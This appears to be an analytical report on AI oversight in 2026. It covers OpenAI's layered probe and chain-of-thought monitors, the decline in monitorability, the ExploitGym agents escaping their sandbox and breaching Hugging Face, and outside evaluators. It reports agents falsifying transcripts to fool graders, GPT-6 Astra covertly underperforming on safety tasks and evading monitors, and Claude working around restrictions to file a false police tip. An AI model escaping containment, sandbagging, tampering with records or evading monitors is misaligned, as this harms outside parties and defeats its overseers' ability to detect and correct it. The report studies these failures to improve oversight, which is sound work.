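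OpenAI extended monitoring again in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during evaluations run without these monitors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

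Under the August rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop a run. This default settles in advance an argument that people would otherwise have during an emergency, when researchers with a deadline might want to continue until somebody proved that something was wrong. Monitoring also takes resources from research, since it adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### The layered system of October 2026

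By 29 October, when OpenAI published a fuller description, it had arranged the monitoring in layers. The first layers use little computing power and check a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What comes in | What goes out | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Possible problems, plus a random sample of the rest | Nobody yet; the next layer starts automatically |
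| Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulation of an evaluation | Nobody yet; an investigating agent takes the case |
| Investigating agents | The agent's wider history and the purpose of the task | A reconstruction of events, for security or for alignment | Alignment staff study failures; for some workloads, security responders get an alert directly |
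| Automated investigation and human response | Transcripts, network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | A decision on whether to alert someone | Security and training teams contain the incident |

The probes are deliberately sensitive and raise many false alarms. OpenAI skips them for its most important reinforcement learning runs and for its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model checks this work directly, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work, which would largely remove the delay in the March system.

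The reviewing model receives the same context that the agent had when it acted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). This helps it assess intent. For example, deleting a folder looks destructive unless the context includes the user's request to delete it.

Security and alignment investigators look at the same activity for different reasons. If an agent leaves its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, someone must intervene at once. An agent that misleads a user about why a task failed may pose no immediate danger, but alignment researchers want to know about it, especially if it keeps happening. Alignment reviewers therefore compare reports to find patterns that a single transcript would not reveal.

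The last layer depends least on what a model writes. An agent may describe its actions inaccurately, but a network log records a connection whether or not the agent mentions it. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. Alerting the training team makes sense because its members know what the run was supposed to do.

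#### Results so far

OpenAI reported that when it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. The real breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also spent three months strengthening its monitors in response to this incident.

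A live case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to pause its frontier reinforcement learning to improve containment. But one success can't show what share of incidents the system catches.

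OpenAI has also adapted the system for customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the company has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. The customer version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, partly for privacy. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. How well an alert is handled then depends on the customer, and a small firm may have nobody qualified to judge it.

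According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the product. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may examine and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee.

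### The decline in monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. In March 2026 the outlook was encouraging. OpenAI and three universities had tested whether models could control their written reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning through a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the study covered more than 13 models, most of which succeeded less than 10% of the time. They controlled their final answers much better, succeeding between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

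GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, used it, identified the mistake and then used it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases. A common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether answers are correct, also seemed to make models worse at controlling their reasoning. These results gave reason to hope that further training would leave the reasoning readable.

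Six months later that hope looked much weaker. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable because it comes from reasoning 10,000 characters long. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to break an instruction. If it had a 10% chance of doing so in every 100 tokens, it would follow the instruction throughout 1,000 tokens about 35% of the time, but throughout 2,500 tokens about 7% of the time.

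A model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to hide anything, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. When they instructed it to evade the monitors, monitorability fell further, and Astra sometimes succeeded in evading them.

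The decline has limits. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding a second line of thought inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) likewise reports that the model could not yet consistently obscure its methods on harder problems. A long and difficult act of sabotage should therefore still leave some readable reasoning. This protection will shrink if models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their steps, as Anthropic's interpretability team expects.

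#### Fewer flags and better behaviour

OpenAI offered the reassurance that most of the worrying results came from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra seemed better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

The second reassurance is weaker than it looks because the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose both models misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving better. Detection probably didn't fall that far, since monitors can also examine actions, and Astra did better on separate tests of staying within its authorised scope. But some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor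 missing more misbehaviour.

The same problem affects OpenAI's measure of metagaming, or reasoning about the test. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that the measure counted only what the model put into words. A later model could score lower just by writing less about its graders.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that Astra's conduct had not improved everywhere. In simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's safeguards removed, it completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. But the institute also found that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before going beyond them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had ample evidence of the problem.

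thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's November report that researchers had noticed Astra doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks. Nobody had asked the model to hide this problem. In most of the affected sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour. In a follow-up test, the model did less of the work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research than when it presented a matched task as capabilities work.

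One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation was that the model underperformed on tasks it judged dubious instead of openly refusing them. That would be less alarming than deliberate sabotage, but the monitor would be about as useful either way. OpenAI's September caveat was based on the failures being largely artificial, but this one occurred in ordinary work.

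OpenAI found that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, a finding thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. thezvi accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects that reading the reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most. The September detection shows that the whole system still catches real incidents, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or completely evade monitors.

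### What white-box monitors could add

OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and is studying activation monitoring among other methods. If a model deliberately does poor work without mentioning it in its reasoning, that decision must still affect the computations that produce its actions, and a probe might detect this using little compute.

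However, *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) points out that the production systems Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in January both use probes to detect misuse, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade a probe. Training data is also better for misuse, because developers can write and label thousands of dangerous requests. Many of the clearest examples of misaligned conduct are transcripts in which the model wrote down what it was doing. A probe trained on those transcripts may learn to detect writing about cheating rather than cheating itself, and would then fail in the same cases as the monitor that reads the text.

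The useful measure of a supplementary monitor is how many of the first monitor's misses it catches, which an average accuracy score does not show. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 serious cases. A probe that catches half of the other 20 would raise the total to 90. Another probe might catch 80 of the 100 when tested alone but only two of the 20 that the text monitor missed, which would raise the total to just 82.

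OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random sample of unflagged activity to the reviewing model. The sample can reveal cases that the probes missed but the reviewing model catches. It is less useful for finding misconduct that leaves no trace in the text, and finding such misconduct is the main reason to want a white-box monitor.

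The layered system also limits the probes to selecting cases for further review. The later layers then rely mainly on text, actions and logs. For now, the probes seem to be there mostly to save computing. If OpenAI wanted them to provide an independent warning about a model's motives, investigators would need to know what to do when a probe gives a strong signal but the transcript looks innocent. Anthropic's investigators faced a similar question after the cybersecurity incidents, and found the evidence from model internals inconclusive without behavioural experiments.

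The rule for written reasoning should also apply to activations, because a model could learn to satisfy a probe, just as Dubach warned it could learn to satisfy a decoder. The training teams would have to avoid optimising against one more signal, and as more parts of the company used probes, it would become harder to keep them all out of the graders.

The sessions in which Astra underperformed could be a good test for a probe, because researchers identified them from the quality of the work, not from the model's reasoning or a monitor's flag. A probe that detected them would add to what chain-of-thought monitoring provides. But a probe could succeed on the matched tasks just by recognising which ones mentioned safety, so researchers would have to compare good and bad work on safety tasks alone. OpenAI's auditor agents could supply more cases. The company already uses the failures these agents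 provoke to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such failures.

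## What the incidents of 2026 showed about gaps between teams

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover that test. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Both companies had put most of their safeguards around released products and ran their own tests with fewer.

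The OpenAI case is better documented. On 26 August OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). This investigation covered only what the agents did and why. Its remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so almost everything known about which staff knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

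### Who owned the test environment

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so the testing is part of preparedness. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

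OpenAI does not name an owner for the test environment. According to its account, researchers launched the test, a shared research service supplied the isolated computers, and security staff handled alerts and repairs. The agents installed software through a server that ran another company's product, and the test questions came from outside authors. OpenAI has also not said who approved restarting the test on 7 July after an earlier security problem.

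Divided ownership matters because the danger came from a combination of facts that different people were likely to know. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

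Someone who knew the benchmark could have predicted that many agents would get stuck. An alignment researcher could have predicted that some stuck agents would try to cheat, and an infrastructure engineer would have known that the agents all shared a server. Nobody seems to have put these facts together beforehand, though this is an inference from what happened. A single owner with the authority to delay the test would have had a reason to ask all three people.

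### From evaluation to security

OpenAI staff had several warnings before they stopped the test.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
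| 27 June | On-call incident responders | Suspicious network activity came from ExploitGym agents, who were using a message board | The responders advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared server | Security staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
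| 19 July | Security staff | A later ExploitGym run was behaving strangely | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same attack | OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day |

Researchers may have failed to warn security in late May, but information was also getting lost within the incident response itself. The on-call responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet eight days later its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

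OpenAI has not explained why the responders let the test continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they probably thought that tracing an alert to ExploitGym explained it. They needed to know whether the agents were still attacking only their assigned targets. Judging that requires knowing how the test is meant to work, and probably talking to the person running it.

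The July repair had a different weakness, in that security staff treated the problem as a set of software flaws and access settings. They fixed these, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. Agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the restart.

The research model had trained while agents were using the earlier message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploring systems they were not meant to access, and that this behaviour had become more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model. Repairing the server could not undo that training. Security staff had good reason to close the hole first, but before anyone launched tens of thousands more agents, an alignment researcher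 should also have examined why agents kept looking for holes.

The alert that finally stopped the test was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after Hugging Face had locked out the other agents. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach while investigating that alert. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

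### From monitoring to evaluation

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left its deployment safeguards off because classifiers that block hacking requests would lower the score. This was a good reason to switch off some safeguards.

That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person, because the score stays the same unless someone stops the run. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company said in August that its monitoring had focused more on coding work than on research workloads. This sounds more like a gap in coverage than a decision about ExploitGym, though OpenAI has not described how it made the choice.

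A monitor for a hacking test would need different instructions from one for ordinary coding, because if it flagged every attempted exploit, staff would soon ignore its alerts. The people who designed the test would have to specify which targets and methods were allowed, and the monitoring team would have to turn those specifications into rules for the monitor.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July. Like the replay OpenAI reported in October, this estimate benefits from hindsight. It also doesn't cover how people would have responded to the alert. Responders had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

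#### How much the missing safeguards explain

The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later added those instructions and the software that surrounds the model in a product, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that a capability test could keep some product safeguards, provided they limit what the model does without making it worse at the permitted task.

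A hundredfold reduction might still not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredth would be seven, and a single agent found the login details that others later used. The comparison is rough, because seven agents would have had much more trouble coordinating a large attack. But even rare behaviour has many chances to occur in a test with tens of thousands of agents.

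The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, but objects to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment. A model still has a problem if it attacks other systems unless its instructions warn it not to. This objection is fair, and it affects which team has to act. The safeguards team can add the instructions, but the people who train the model have to deal with its tendency to attack.

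It is less clear how much alignment training the research model had missed. OpenAI says that research workloads often lack the safeguards used in its products, including "safety classifiers and model training", but does not say outright that this model had no alignment training. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to assist without refusing. Missing alignment training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had prepared for release, also took part.

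### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and locked away the research model's weights. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also plans to test the alignment of models it uses only internally.

Several of the other changes respond directly to the decisions of June and July:

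- OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.
- The rules will specify which teams have to respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- New software will let responders halt every run of a particular test at once.
- OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond.

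Together with the 30-minute rule for pausing an activity, these changes would probably have led to a different decision on 27 June. They would have helped less with the design of the test, because incident rules apply once something has gone wrong, and the impossible tasks and the shared server were there from the start. OpenAI has strengthened the isolation of its research computers, but its published plan does not make one person responsible for checking a dangerous test as a whole before it begins.

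The company did bring the two kinds of expertise together to explain the incident, but it could have been useful to do so earlier, on 5 July. A technical lead from the alignment team and a staff member who works on security presented the incident jointly at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to SC Media (2026).

### No evidence from the models' internals

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, observed that neither investigation used evidence from inside the models. He based this partly on the fact that neither report contains words such as "activation" and "interpretability". A word count could miss an analysis that used other terms, but the investigators' descriptions of their evidence support his claim. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning, actions and final outputs, along with security records. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts, the agents'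 messages to one another and conversations with nine researchers.

Containment is part of the reason. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, so the outside investigators could not question it, and they were told that OpenAI's own researchers could not either. Containing a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also removed the main evidence for anyone who might have studied its activations. A security team and an interpretability team could agree in advance to keep a copy on an isolated machine and replay the transcripts through it.

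Internal evidence might not have changed the main conclusions. The agents often wrote openly that they were cheating or acting outside their task, so their immediate motives were fairly clear.

Evidence that did not depend on the transcripts would still have been a useful check here, because the agents had tried to tamper with their transcripts to fool an automated grader. Wijk and colleagues, who were outside investigators, found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, since Wijk and colleagues found the altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them.

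### Anthropic's tests and the real internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and found break-ins at three organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and later investigated their causes. Anthropic already had the evidence, but it seems nobody had been looking for this kind of problem until a competitor reported one.

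Responsibility for these evaluations was divided between two companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. Either company could have tested the connection before starting, and each may have assumed that the other had.

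*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic then built for its test environments. It looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to the safeguard that OpenAI's test lacked.

The incidents Anthropic reported on 9 October were milder but harder to fit into that system. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the company said, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

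In one July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The weakness was in the supervision around the model. Haiku 4.5 was an established public model, not an experimental one being tested before its safeguards were ready. A classifier designed to detect escapes might also have missed the tip, because a model with permission to use the web can fill in a form without escaping.

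Suspending live access is a stronger remedy, but developers need to know how agents behave on real websites, and a model may recognise a copy of a site as a test. The suspension also covers only evaluations, but some of the reported actions came from internal use. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting models read live pages but requiring a person to approve anything the models submit.

### From detection to disclosure

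The false tip took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, which supports Anthropic's view that the impact was small. But the company could not have known in July that the police would disregard it. If the police had acted on the tip, they might have spent those two months following a false lead.

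The two months include the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Delays at these two stages would need different fixes. Slow detection would mean that nobody was checking what models submitted to real websites. If staff knew about the tip for weeks, the problem would more likely be that no one was clearly responsible for telling outsiders, or that staff were waiting for an internal investigation to finish.

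OpenAI's last step was much faster. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a connection and told the public the day after. But its agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated research. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack. It is unclear whether the team that noticed unauthorised internet access in late May saw that it included the use of these credentials. If someone had followed up that observation at the time, Hugging Face might have had a warning more than six weeks before the breach.

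OpenAI's new procedures will specify who decides when to notify affected parties. That should help, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it works unless the companies also publish when they noticed each incident and when they told the people affected. A deadline that starts when staff learn that a model has acted on someone else's system would be easier to check than a promise to report once an investigation is complete.

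## Outside evaluators and the staff who work with them

Outside evaluators began by testing models. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, according to OpenAI. Their results supplemented the company's own preparedness tests. By 2026 outsiders were also criticising the companies' written arguments about risk, attacking their internal monitors and investigating an incident. Although testers can learn a lot from a model's outputs, investigating an incident also requires internal records and people who can explain them.

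### Three arrangements

| | Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models, 2025 | METR investigates an incident at OpenAI, 2026 | METR reviews an Anthropic risk report, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One summer | Six days on site | About seven weeks |
| Outputs | Yes | Yes, in transcripts of the incident | Yes, from METR's separate tests |
| Written reasoning | Unclear | Yes, in raw form | Not among the evidence METR lists |
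| Staff | No interviews known | Nine researchers | Written exchanges |
| Model internals | None known | No | None known |
| Publication | Both companies published results | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic could veto the review |

In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's tests placed models in difficult simulated situations, often over many turns of conversation. Anthropic said it wanted to compare notes because these scenarios involve too many design choices for one team to explore (quoted in VentureBeat). Another advantage of using a rival's tests is that a developer is less likely to have fitted its model to them.

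OpenAI said that Anthropic had found several areas where OpenAI's models could improve, such as their willingness to cooperate with misuse, and that these generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. The exercise therefore seems to have mostly confirmed known problems. Taking it much further would be hard because neither company is likely to show a competitor its training data or weights.

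METR could investigate OpenAI in more depth because it does not sell models. Its agreement of 29 July 2026 covered seven questions about the agents that attacked Hugging Face and allowed two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

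Six days was still very little time, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one million. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model belonged to the company under investigation and had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and expected that they had missed others.

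METR had asked for more access than this in its general proposal for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI could do neither, so they could describe what the agents did but not trace it to the agents' training.

OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could describe the terms of the arrangement and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing of that kind except where the report noted it. The investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by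 their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports begin with the company's own argument. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and other material. In spring 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR received an unpublished supplement and could question staff in a shared Slack channel.

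The claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

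METR learned about the missing answer only through its correspondence with Anthropic, so someone who had only the public report could not have corrected the count. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and the model's months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

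### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

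Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share other information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

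METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. One evaluator in that tier, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

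Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table gives the terms of the first phase.

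| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
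| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Unclear | General findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators can't use the company's Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety commitments. This criticism seems right. However, narrow access can still be deep. METR can take samples from checkpoints of the largest run, read the monitoring records and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Few ordinary employees would have the time to do that.

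Goodfire's work is the clearest case of outsiders using interpretability inside a frontier developer. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire, though, so the work's independence is less certain.

Anthropic's arrangement is further along than OpenAI's, because the METR team already has its access. OpenAI's agreements are only a few weeks old, and some of the plans are not yet firm. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on agreement about its scope, and a longer assessment by Transluce is intended for early 2027.

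OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google also signed the accord, but it is unclear how much access Google DeepMind will give. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

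### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

In a statement published by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

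Balesni had also been working on monitorability. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

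Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. It also said that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

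OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved, who received it or whether all three did the same thing. It has not published the investigation's findings, and no independent body is known to have reviewed them. Outsiders therefore can't establish which account is right. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. In that case, it matters how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, while the researchers say the company was developing its procedures during the investigation. OpenAI may also have had different reasons in each case, since the reason Wang says she was given has nothing to do with METR.

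The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to do things that had been a normal part of their work. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow. Without discussing any individual, OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, with invented examples of what staff may and may not share.

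Outside evaluators depend on conversations with a developer's staff. At OpenAI, METR's investigators had to ask researchers how the company had assembled its datasets. One researcher helped them check about 18.8 million files that were not in the data they had been given. If staff who know about gaps in the data say as little as possible, evaluators may not know what to ask for.

### Secrecy and candour

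Companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff share. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times, which the companies would need time to fix before anyone published the details.

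Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) reports that its protections for confidential material include restricting logins to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Smaller evaluators may struggle to pay for similar security.

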